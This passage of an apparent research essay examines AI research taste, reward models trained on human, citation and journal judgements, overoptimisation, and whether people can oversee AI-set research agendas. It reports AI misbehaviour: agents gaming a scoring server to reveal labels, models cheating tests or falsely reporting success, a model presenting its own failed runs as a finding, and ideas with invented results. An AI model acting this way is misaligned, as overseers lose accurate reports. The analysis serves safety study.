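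TasteVal, where Opus 5.5 succeeded, sets a different kind of task from Epoch's planning tasks. A TasteVal participant starts with a clear goal and gets a score after each attempt, so a poor first experiment can lead to a better second one. In Epoch's tasks, the models had to work out what a useful experiment would look like, and employees judged the plan. Models may be good at improving an experiment once they have a score, but worse at deciding what to measure, which would explain the seemingly conflicting results.

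By November, models had improved, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six it tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to human work that was better by Epoch's standard. If Epoch's graders were right, this preference is a reason to be cautious about letting a model choose between its own proposals and a person's. The grades can't show whether the models saw merits that the graders missed.

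### Which parts of taste have passed experts

The strongest evidence that a model has surpassed experts is about experimental taste on fixed problems where progress is easy to measure. The problems in TasteVal needed only one chip, and scoring a submission typically took less than ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that research at leading AI companies is much larger in scale and rarely has such a clean measure of progress. Within those limits, the result is convincing because Opus 5.5 achieved better scores with less computing, and this comparison doesn't depend on anyone agreeing with its choices. An AI auditor also looked for cheating and flagged none of its final submissions.

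People still seem to be better at one part of research taste, drawing the right conclusions. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway through.

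GPT-6 Astra made a more serious error in one of Epoch's tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, it limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. These observations of particular models are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a model can be efficient at finding better results while being less careful than an expert about what those results mean.

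No comparable measurement exists for problem choice. Kanke let agents choose what to investigate but had no human participants, and *IdeaTaste* compared proposals with human papers but did not carry out the proposals. We can't reliably tell from these tests whether a model is already better than experts at choosing problems, or much worse.

Problem choice could plausibly improve along with experimental taste, since both draw on knowledge of the field and the ability to predict results. But a model in TasteVal can learn from dozens of quick experiments, while someone who chooses a problem may wait years to find out whether it mattered. Greater general ability doesn't guarantee better problem choice either. In the study by Baig and colleagues, the most capable models were not reliably better at predicting which proposals researchers would prefer.

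Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on whether AI's ability to choose problems improves as fast as its ability to design experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn assumed it does when they put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, which estimates how quickly AI could speed up its own development. The model's estimate of the chance that better research taste alone would make progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and note that their figures would be upper bounds if the ability to choose problems improves more slowly.

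## What happens when human judgement of importance becomes a training signal?

When people approve or reject research proposals one at a time, each mistake affects one project. If a developer trains a model on their verdicts, the same mistakes can influence everything the model proposes afterwards. But training also pools thousands of verdicts, so the model may judge proposals better than any of the people it learned from. Both effects can occur in the same model, because pooling averages out the mistakes that differ from person to person but not the ones people share.

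### How preferences become proposals

Developers usually start by asking people to compare pairs of outputs, which here would be research proposals. They then train a reward model, which gives each proposal a score, to predict those choices. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer a proposal with score a to one with score b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

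Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance.

The scores can then shape an AI system's proposals in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the system writes n proposals and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning makes the system more likely to write proposals like those that scored well, so that it eventually writes them on the first attempt. Either way, the reward model scores far more proposals than people could read, so nobody checks most of the scores.

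### Why averaging has a limit

Suppose that a judge's score for a proposal is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts. True value has a variance of 1. Shared bias, the error that every judge makes about that proposal, also has a variance of 1. Private noise has a variance of 3. The correlation between the score and true value is then

r = 1 / √(1 + 1 + 3) ≈ 0.45

and the chance that the judge prefers the better of two random proposals is

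½ + arcsin(r)/π ≈ 65%.

Averaging the scores of k judges divides the variance of the noise by k but does not change the bias. The last column of the table shows the average gain in true value, in standard deviations, from picking the highest-scoring of ten random proposals. A perfect judge gains 1.54, and any other judge gains r times as much.

| Judge | Correlation with value | Pairwise accuracy | Gain from the best of ten |
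|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.45 | 65% | 0.69 |
| Average of five judges | 0.62 | 71% | 0.95 |
| Unlimited panel | 0.71 | 75% | 1.09 |
| Perfect judge | 1 | 100% | 1.54 |

Even a panel of unlimited size is right only 75% of the time, because a bias the judges share accounts for half of the variance in its average score. Removing that bias would raise the panel's accuracy to 100%, but would raise a single judge's only from 65% to 67%. A bias too small to notice in individual reviews can therefore become the main source of error when a developer trains on thousands of them.

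The variances are invented, and nobody has measured how much bias experts share when they judge the importance of research. Agreement between judges would not reveal shared bias. Two of these judges would agree on 63% of pairs, and someone who assumed their errors were independent would infer that each is right 76% of the time, when the true figure is 65%.

### When a model surpasses its teachers

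A reward model with enough capacity, trained on a very large number of these judges' comparisons, would learn to score proposals as the unlimited panel does. It would be right 75% of the time, although each judge was right only 65% of the time.

Researchers have produced this effect in settings where they know the right answers. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. It did so when it chose its most probable moves, which amounts to following the majority and ignoring individual blunders. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) trained a small language model on statements from simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

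Such weak experts can teach a good model only because there are many possible wrong answers, so their errors are spread out and the correct answer is still the most common. When judges choose between two proposals, every wrong vote goes to the same one, so pooling their votes helps only if they are right more than half the time.

Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which majority voting cannot correct. A model can still surpass the people it learns from if they write mostly about what they know, because it then learns each topic mainly from those who understand it. Applying this to research proposals would require knowing whose judgement to trust on each topic.

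A model that has learned its human judges' shared errors can also do better in testing than one that has not. Suppose a developer compares two models by how often they match the verdicts of a new judge from the same population. In the worked example, a model that scores proposals as the unlimited panel does would match 72% of the verdicts, while a model that scores every proposal at its true value would match only 65%. The developer would therefore choose the worse model.

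Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that a student inherits only those shared errors it can represent. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other. The proofs cover linear learners, which are much simpler than language models, but they suggest which biases to worry about. A preference for confident prose or fashionable methods follows a pattern in the text, so a language model can easily learn it. If half the shared bias in the earlier worked example followed no pattern that the model could learn, the model's accuracy would rise from 75% to 80%.

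Li and Cai also show that comparing supervisors cannot reveal an error they all make. If every supervisor overrates a proposal by the same amount, the differences between their scores stay the same. Finding the error requires some correct labels, and for the importance of research those may take years to obtain.

### Weak teachers and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this idea as a model of the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. The study used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and trained a larger model on its imperfect labels. The larger model could end up more accurate than the small one. In the worked example, the small model is 65% accurate and the larger one reaches 75%. That closes 29% of the gap between the small model and a larger model trained on correct labels, which would be 100% accurate.

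*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's April 2026 project, an automated follow-up to this work in which Claude agents closed 97% of the gap. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Several of the agents' methods used the student's own knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, corrected the labels accordingly, and closed 78% of the gap. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the text, and closed 75%.

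These methods can correct even a teacher's consistent errors, as long as the student already has the knowledge needed to correct them. That is encouraging for research taste if general training has given a model better judgement than its reviewers. But if the model learned from the same literature as the reviewers, it may share their biases and repeat their mistakes instead of correcting them.

The 97% also depended on a server that scored the agents' predictions against the correct answers as often as they asked, and no such score exists for importance. The students learned only from weak labels, but the agents chose which methods to keep using scores based on the true labels. Some agents exploited the server further by training with many random seeds and keeping the run that happened to score best, or by changing a single answer to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct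 label.

The best method Wen and colleagues tested also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they did not draw out the model's own preferences well enough, so the method might still work at that scale.

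### What happens as optimisation increases

A reward model that is right 75% of the time can still be useful, but the score it gives to a selected proposal will be too high. If value and error are independent and normal, and both average zero, the expected true value of a proposal with score s is

s × (variance of value) / (variance of score).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and interpret it as optimisation effort divided between real quality and noise. For the unlimited panel, the ratio is one half. The panel would give the best of ten proposals an average score of 2.18, but the proposal's true value would average 1.09, and the other half of the score would be bias.

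The split can be worse if an AI's proposals vary more in persuasiveness than in value. If the variance of the shared bias were 9 instead of 1, only a tenth of the increase in approval would reflect an increase in value. Reinforcement learning could cause such a shift by itself, since making a proposal sound important may be easier than finding an important problem.

Under this formula, selecting harder never lowers the expected value. Gao and colleagues found that in practice it can. Because human labels are expensive, they had a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its preferences. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

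R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the formula predicts no gain at all over the original model. For reinforcement learning the formula is slightly different, but it also has a peak.

Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that behaviour, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that less capable models relied more on simple features such as length.

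More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted distance from the original model, equal to d². If data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The law also implies that a developer with few comparisons should stop optimising early, because a larger K adds risk without adding value.

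Both studies treat the gold model as the truth, so they measure how well a reward model copies its judges, not whether the judges are right. Any bias the human judges share would be part of the gold score. In the worked example, unlimited comparisons would bring a reward model only up to the panel's 75%, and the gold score would not reveal the remaining errors.

There is evidence that human approval can rise without a matching rise in quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern in which the score a model is trained to increase keeps improving while the real quality of its answers stalls and then declines. Models gain approval by writing longer answers, agreeing with the user or making up reasoning. These findings come from general tasks rather than research proposals, but a reviewer of proposals has even less to check an answer against,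 which is one reason Bowkis and colleagues worry about training on human approval.

### Rare but extreme errors

The decline in the gold score suggests that errors can get worse as the search goes further from ordinary outputs. To see how, suppose the reward model in the worked example matches the unlimited panel, except that one proposal in a thousand has a feature that adds ten points to its score without making it more valuable. The table shows the average gain in true value from picking the highest-scoring proposal.

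| Proposals to choose from | Normal errors only | With the rare extreme error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

With ten proposals, the error almost never comes up. A test of the reward model on a few hundred random pairs would probably miss it too. With a thousand proposals, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, and a flawed proposal nearly always wins. The developer would have done better to stop at a hundred proposals.

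A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When errors are heavy-tailed, searching through more proposals turns up ever larger errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the score threshold for choosing proposals rises, the choice eventually becomes no better than random. If errors and value both have light tails and value has no upper limit, the gain over random choice keeps growing as the threshold rises.

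Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two reward models for chatbots and found that the distributions looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But the reassuring proof also requires errors to be independent of value, and they point out that in practice errors probably aren't. They also did not test research proposals, where a reward model can go wrong in different ways.

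Heavy tails can also work in a developer's favour. A few projects may be worth far more than the rest, as citation counts suggest. If value has heavier tails than judges' errors do, an extreme score is more likely to come from an exceptional proposal than from a large error. This requires judges who can recognise an exceptional proposal and a scale that lets them score it far above the others. A five-point scale limits the damage from any one error, but it also gives a very good proposal the same score as one that could transform a field.

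### Training on citations

Expert comparisons of research proposals are slow to collect, whereas citations already exist for millions of papers. The ten researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues produced at most 540 comparisons of proposals for the same question in about 90 hours. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

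Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citation counts to train a reward model called Scientific Judge. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they built 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and around the same time, and one led the other by at least eight citations and at least 30%. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose a paper, and training rewarded it for choosing the one with more citations.

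The table gives the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter version. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it for both orderings of the papers.

| Test | How far apart the two papers were | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | At least 32 citations and 50% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | At least 12 or 32 citations, by field, and 50% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
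| Review scores at ICLR | Drawn from the top and bottom tenths | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | At least 96 points and 50% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | At least 24 citations and 75% | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Training clearly improved the model's accuracy on new papers. It also improved accuracy by about ten percentage points when both papers were linked to the same computer scientist or had very similar topics, so the model was not just recognising famous authors or popular subjects. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6% on the main test, and the difference from the trained model's 82.7% could be chance.

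The tests inflate accuracy by leaving out close calls. In the worked example, a single judge correctly ranks about 65% of random pairs, 76% of pairs whose true values differ by two standard deviations, and 86% of pairs that differ by three. Choosing between several promising proposals is harder than any of the tests in the table.

Abstracts also usually report results, which nobody has when choosing a project. The tests do not show how accurate Scientific Judge would be without those results.

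Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-up ideas to a given paper. For each paper, Scientific Thinker wrote several ideas, the judge compared every pair, and ideas that won more often earned a higher reward. Three other AI models compared its ideas with those of the same model before training, and chose the trained model's idea for 81.5% of 200 papers.

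Much of that improvement appeared even without citation data. When Tong and colleagues used a reward model not trained on citations, the resulting ideas still won 73.0% of the time. Training a model to score well with one language model apparently makes its ideas score better with others. The citation data added 8.5 points, or 12.5 points for papers published later in the year.

In the study by Tong and colleagues, nobody carried out any of the ideas or had human experts judge them. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out AI-written ideas, the ideas lost the lead reviewers had given them on paper, so a high win rate on paper is weak evidence of value. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest carrying out some of the ideas.

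### Rewards for a particular research goal

Comparing unrelated papers may teach a reward model which topics are popular more than which ideas are good. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticise Scientific Judge for this and try to avoid it. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea for reaching it from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. Their reward model used the goal and idea to predict which of five levels of citations per year each paper had reached. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and 20% for random guessing.

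This design doesn't fully address the criticism. Each paper supplied only one idea for its goal, so the reward model could predict citations well by recognising popular goals. A reward model used to train a system that proposes ideas has to rank different ideas for the same goal, and Kale and colleagues did not measure how well theirs does that. They also adjusted citations for a paper's age but not for its field.

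Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of ideas that AI evaluators judged impactful from 31% to 52%. For each of 7,472 goals, three evaluators compared a generated idea with the one from the original paper, and the idea passed if at least two of the three judged it impactful by comparison. But their standards differed widely. GPT-5.1 passed 20% of the trained model's ideas, and GPT-4.1 passed 82% of the same ideas. All three rated the trained model higher, so the improvement is consistent, but the percentages are a poor measure of how good the ideas are.

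Kale and colleagues report that training made the ideas more concrete, with clearer components and steps. That could be a real improvement, since *IdeaTaste* concludes that AI systems have more trouble turning research directions into concrete approaches than finding the directions. But one of their examples suggests that the ideas may instead look better because they include invented results. The trained model proposed a method for detecting fake faces and stated that it achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built or tested it. The evaluators judged this idea impactful, but not the two earlier versions. Such a claim in a published paper usually reflects work that someone has done, but it can be added to a proposal without any work. A reward model that has learned to associate such claims with citations will therefore encourage the system to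 invent results.

### Training on where research was published

Journal placements are another large record of past judgements. The concurrent study *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) trained models to predict which of four journal tiers had published a piece of research. The models read short pitches that contained the question and theory but no methods, results or names. This is closer to judging a proposal than reading an abstract is. Across eight social sciences, the accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

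For management research, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

| Judge of 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading AI models, without special training | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of experts, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Best specially trained model | 59.2% |

The trained model was much better than the experts at this task. One might expect this if a journal's decisions pool many people's judgement and so remove much of the noise. The experts' votes pooled only about three ratings per pitch.

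Part of the gap, though, is about where to draw the lines between tiers. The experts hardly agreed on exact tiers (0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance) but agreed moderately on the order of the pitches (0.31). Claude Opus 4.6, one of the untrained models, put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When asked which of two pitches had appeared in the better journal, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time without training and 84.3% with it. So the untrained models could rank pitches fairly well, and training improved their ranking less than their tier assignments. The experts did not take this pairwise test, so it is unclear how far behind they would have been.

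The tier of journal that publishes a study also depends on how well the researchers did the work, which the pitch does not show. An expert who recognises an excellent question behind a badly run study gets no credit for it. All the pitches came from published articles, so the models never learned from work that every journal rejected.

Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit journals' biases, including a preference for incremental over novel work. They propose using the models to sort submissions, acting directly on the most confident predictions and sending the rest to human reviewers. The most confident tenth of predictions matched the publication record 94.6% of the time on average. But this confidence is about what journals would do. If journals consistently undervalue some kind of work, a model can reject it with high confidence, and human reviewers would no longer see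 it.

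## Can people oversee a research agenda set by a better judge than themselves?

Suppose a model does become better than its overseers at judging which problems matter. The overseers then have to decide when to overrule it, and their own opinion of a proposal is a poor reason to do so. If the model picks the better of two projects 80% of the time, a person does so 65% of the time, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree the model is right with probability

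(0.80 × 0.35) / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) ≈ 68%.

A person who overruled the model at every disagreement would lower the accuracy of the choices from 80% to 65%.

This assumes that the model is trying to pick the projects people would value most, which is one of the things overseers want to check. They therefore need checks that work even when their overall judgement is worse than the model's, such as finding a false premise in a proposal. Researchers disagree about how much such checks can establish.

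### Why errors in AI research could be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Each generation of agents would help people assess whether the next one is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no agent is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. One task that worries them is steering the research, which involves judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

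They expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than errors in human research, for five reasons. One is that training an AI to win reviewers' approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. In the first study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their ratings for excitement and hardly at all with their ratings for feasibility. A model trained on such scores could learn to propose exciting projects that nobody can carry out, and the same reviewers would struggle to notice.

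AI systems also make mistakes that people would be unlikely to make, so a reviewer may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Agents that share training data and methods may also make the same mistakes. Suppose an agenda has ten projects, each with a 20% chance of being misguided. The chance that all ten are misguided is about one in ten million if the risks are independent, but 20% if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption. A reviewer who judged the projects one at a time could not distinguish these cases, because each project looks equally good in both. Kanke's agents often began with the same experiment, which gives some reason to expect this problem in practice.

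The volume of work adds to the difficulty, because hurried reviewers are likely to miss more. Finally, the case for a project may depend on concepts that people cannot follow. This last reason is the most speculative, but extra reviewers and time would do the least to fix it.

These are mostly predictions, though Bowkis and colleagues cite errors in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Nobody has compared how many errors in human and AI research survive the same review.

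People have also steered research badly without AI. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on little evidence, in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues think science recovered from such mistakes through repeated testing more than through good individual judgement. They doubt that alignment research can rely on this, because developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

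### Is checking easier than producing?

The opposing view is that people can usually check work they could not have done themselves. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) gives the example of a bug in a large program, which is hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points out the line and an input that makes it fail. Buyers can also choose between smartphones they could never build. Leike claims that the principle also holds for academic research, including alignment research, and had already listed it as a reason for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

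Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every area of research and development. But he expects some of the highest-level questions in alignment to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, because experiments will not settle them. Which research agenda to pursue is plausibly one of those questions.

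In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. That research could then help automate what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where experiments and formal methods don't help much.

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, rejects the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks the principle seems universal because people mostly think of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

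One commenter replied that this matters little if the person checking can refuse unclear cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand over six inches tall and gets one barely over can ask for a taller pile. Wentworth answered that this does not help against an adversary who looks for cases that fool the person checking. Wentworth added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error.

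The commenter then noted that it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that someone else has found. An AI assistant could look for the holes, and people could check the ones it reports. Another commenter pointed out that people still could not confirm the assistant's report that there are none.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a large difference between his and Christiano's views of AI to their disagreement about how easy it is to check work. If checking is easy, people can safely delegate the work.

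### Why importance is hard to check

To say that a problem is the best one to work on is to compare it with every alternative. If V is the expected value of working on a problem, the claim about problem x is that

V(x) ≥ V(y) for every available problem y.

Listing worse problems can't prove that an AI chose the best one, though a single better problem would disprove it. The same is true of security, where failing to find holes in a program doesn't prove it has none. But someone who finds a hole can prove it by breaking in, while someone who proposes a better problem has only made another claim about importance.

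Comparing the effort of checking with the effort of producing is also less informative for problem choice than for proofs. A proof can take years to find and an hour to check. A language model can write a research question in seconds, but the hard part is deciding which question deserves the next year of work, and a reviewer checking that decision has to redo much of it.

Leike is optimistic in his more recent *Alignment is not solved* (2026) because he thinks developers only need an AI researcher about as good as people, whose work human experts can still understand. Understanding the work would help experts find faulty code or a badly designed experiment. But the researchers Baig and colleagues studied read short proposals in their own broad field and still agreed about them barely more often than chance, so understanding a proposal is evidently not enough to judge whether it is worth pursuing.

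Leike acknowledges that research taste could become a bottleneck, and that work on hard fuzzy tasks made little progress in 2025. But Leike says that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time. Many important decisions take little time, and a mistaken choice of problem can waste all the time spent working on it.

Some flaws in an argument that a problem is important are easy to confirm, though. Another team may already have answered the question, or the proposal may concern a product that nobody uses. In Gupta and Pruthi's experiments, AI models recognised disguised copies far more often when they had both texts than when they had to find the original themselves, so checking a reported flaw was easier than finding it. Christiano's view is therefore most convincing for specific flaws of this kind, and Wentworth's for the overall claim that a problem is the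 right one to work on.

### Breaking down one question of importance

Scalable oversight aims to help people supervise work they could not judge unaided, often by dividing a hard question into easier ones. A team might face the hard question of whether the measurement proposed earlier, of whether an AI inside a safeguard picks up clues that would help it attack, matters more than anything else the team could do in the next few months.

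| Smaller question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do developers use this kind of safeguard? | Ask them |
| Do current tests leave out these clues? | Read the test instructions |
| Has anyone already measured their effect? | Search the literature |
| Do the clues help an attacker at all? | Run a small pilot study |
| Will developers still use the safeguard when the results arrive? | Forecast |
| Would the results lead them to change it? | Forecast |
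| How much good would the change do, compared with the other project? | Judgement |

A person could check the answers to the first four questions, and a bad answer to any of them might be enough to reject the project. Reviewers are most likely to disagree about the last three. Suppose the change would be worth 100 units and the other project is worth 15. If there is a 70% chance that developers will still use the safeguard and a 30% chance that the results would lead them to change it, and the two are independent, the project is worth 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 21 units, and the team should choose it. A reviewer who agrees with every checkable fact but puts the second chance at 10% would value the project at 7 units and choose the other one.

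Combining the answers takes judgement too. If the two forecasts are related, the chance that both come true could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, so the project could be worth between 0 and 30 units. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current methods handle this badly because they mostly treat answers as steps in a proof rather than as uncertain estimates that depend on each other. The researchers still expect breaking a question down to help whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

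Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 so that the judge wouldn't have to check every part. Here, one AI would argue for the safeguard project and a second for the alternative. The second might dispute the claim that developers would respond to the results. The first could point to an earlier case in which developers changed a safeguard after a similar finding, and the second could reply that the earlier finding was far more alarming. The human judge would then only have to decide whether the earlier case is a good guide to this one.

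That is much easier than evaluating the whole project, but it is still a judgement call, and it could decide the debate. A debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that nobody can find the flaw in it. Two debaters with similar training may overlook the same fact. When each is defending one project, neither has a reason to mention a third that is better than both, unless the rules reward it. Irving co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so one of the people who proposed debate doubts that existing versions are enough for this kind of task.

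### What AI assistance has done for human judges

Assistance can help judges a great deal when the answer is in a text they have not read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two AI debaters argue for different answers to questions about a story. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote it to the judges. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges weaker than the debaters, the figures were 76% and 48%.

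Debaters can settle what happened in a story by quoting it, but they have no comparable way to settle whether a research problem is important. The result therefore supports using debate for the factual parts of a research proposal more than for the remaining judgement about its importance.

Leike describes another experiment, in which people found more flaws in summaries when they also saw an AI model's critiques, though he called the effect fairly subtle. Some of the summaries were written by AI and some by people. As in the debate experiment, the judges could check the material against a source text.

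The closest evidence on questions without a source text comes from philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short position texts. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target was to the position and how successfully it attacked that target. The dataset is based on the premise that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether an argument for or against it is good.

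One position text contains an argument that is supposed to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only describes someone's belief, and three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The same experts gave 0.95 or more to another critique, which correctly locates the moral claim in the second premise. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the first critique 0.9.

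To test the ratings, four to six people independently rated 52 critiques and then discussed them in meetings totaling seven to eight hours. The table shows how far ratings were from the group's final average, combined across the different scales. Lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
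| Individual experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper, after double-checking with AI ratings available | 0.077 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Cooper's ratings moved much closer to the group's average when she double-checked them with AI ratings in front of her, before she had seen the other experts' ratings or joined the discussion. This is better evidence for double-checking than for AI assistance, because nobody measured how much double-checking would have helped without the AI, and Cooper and colleagues report that the AI ratings seemed to add little. Cooper was also a member of the group, so her own final ratings made up between a sixth and a quarter of the average.

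The discussion resolved nearly all the large disagreements. In one case, the experts largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. This supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. But everyone took part in the same discussion, so there was no second group for comparison. In the NIH experiment, discussion made members of a panel agree more with each other but not with other panels.

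The experts' independent ratings are stronger evidence. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe a larger version of the dataset, LMCA, with 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings. They estimate from how well the experts agreed that the human ratings would correlate at about 0.85 with ideal ones, a figure Epoch AI also reports. If both sets of ratings were normally distributed, the human ratings would put about 82% of random pairs of arguments in the right order. The agreement Baig and colleagues found before discussion implies that human ratings of research proposals would order at most about 62% of pairs correctly.

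Part of that difference probably arises because the dataset contains many plainly weak critiques, whereas the proposals had already passed several rounds of selection. Both estimates also count any errors the experts share as correct answers. Still, the comparison gives some reason to ask reviewers to rate particular objections to a proposal instead of giving it an overall score.

AI models are catching up with the experts at this task but have not matched them. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on an index that gives LMCA a weight of 60%, compared with an estimated ceiling of 91. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple additional training can bring out a model's ability to rate such arguments, and suggests using this to build reward models.

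To judge how important a project is, someone with perfect ratings of every objection would still have to weigh a strong but minor objection against a weaker one that threatens the whole case. Cooper and colleagues plausibly assume that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions, but their test does not measure whether it does.

### Ranking, rejecting and noticing what is missing

There is little evidence that people can rank good research agendas well, which an overseer must do to pick the best of them. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees barely agreed on which papers belonged in the top few per cent. When two NIH grants both scored well enough to be plausible candidates for funding, the one with the better score was also the more cited only 54% of the time. If an AI's proposals are all competent, its overseers will mostly face choices like these, and their rankings will add little.

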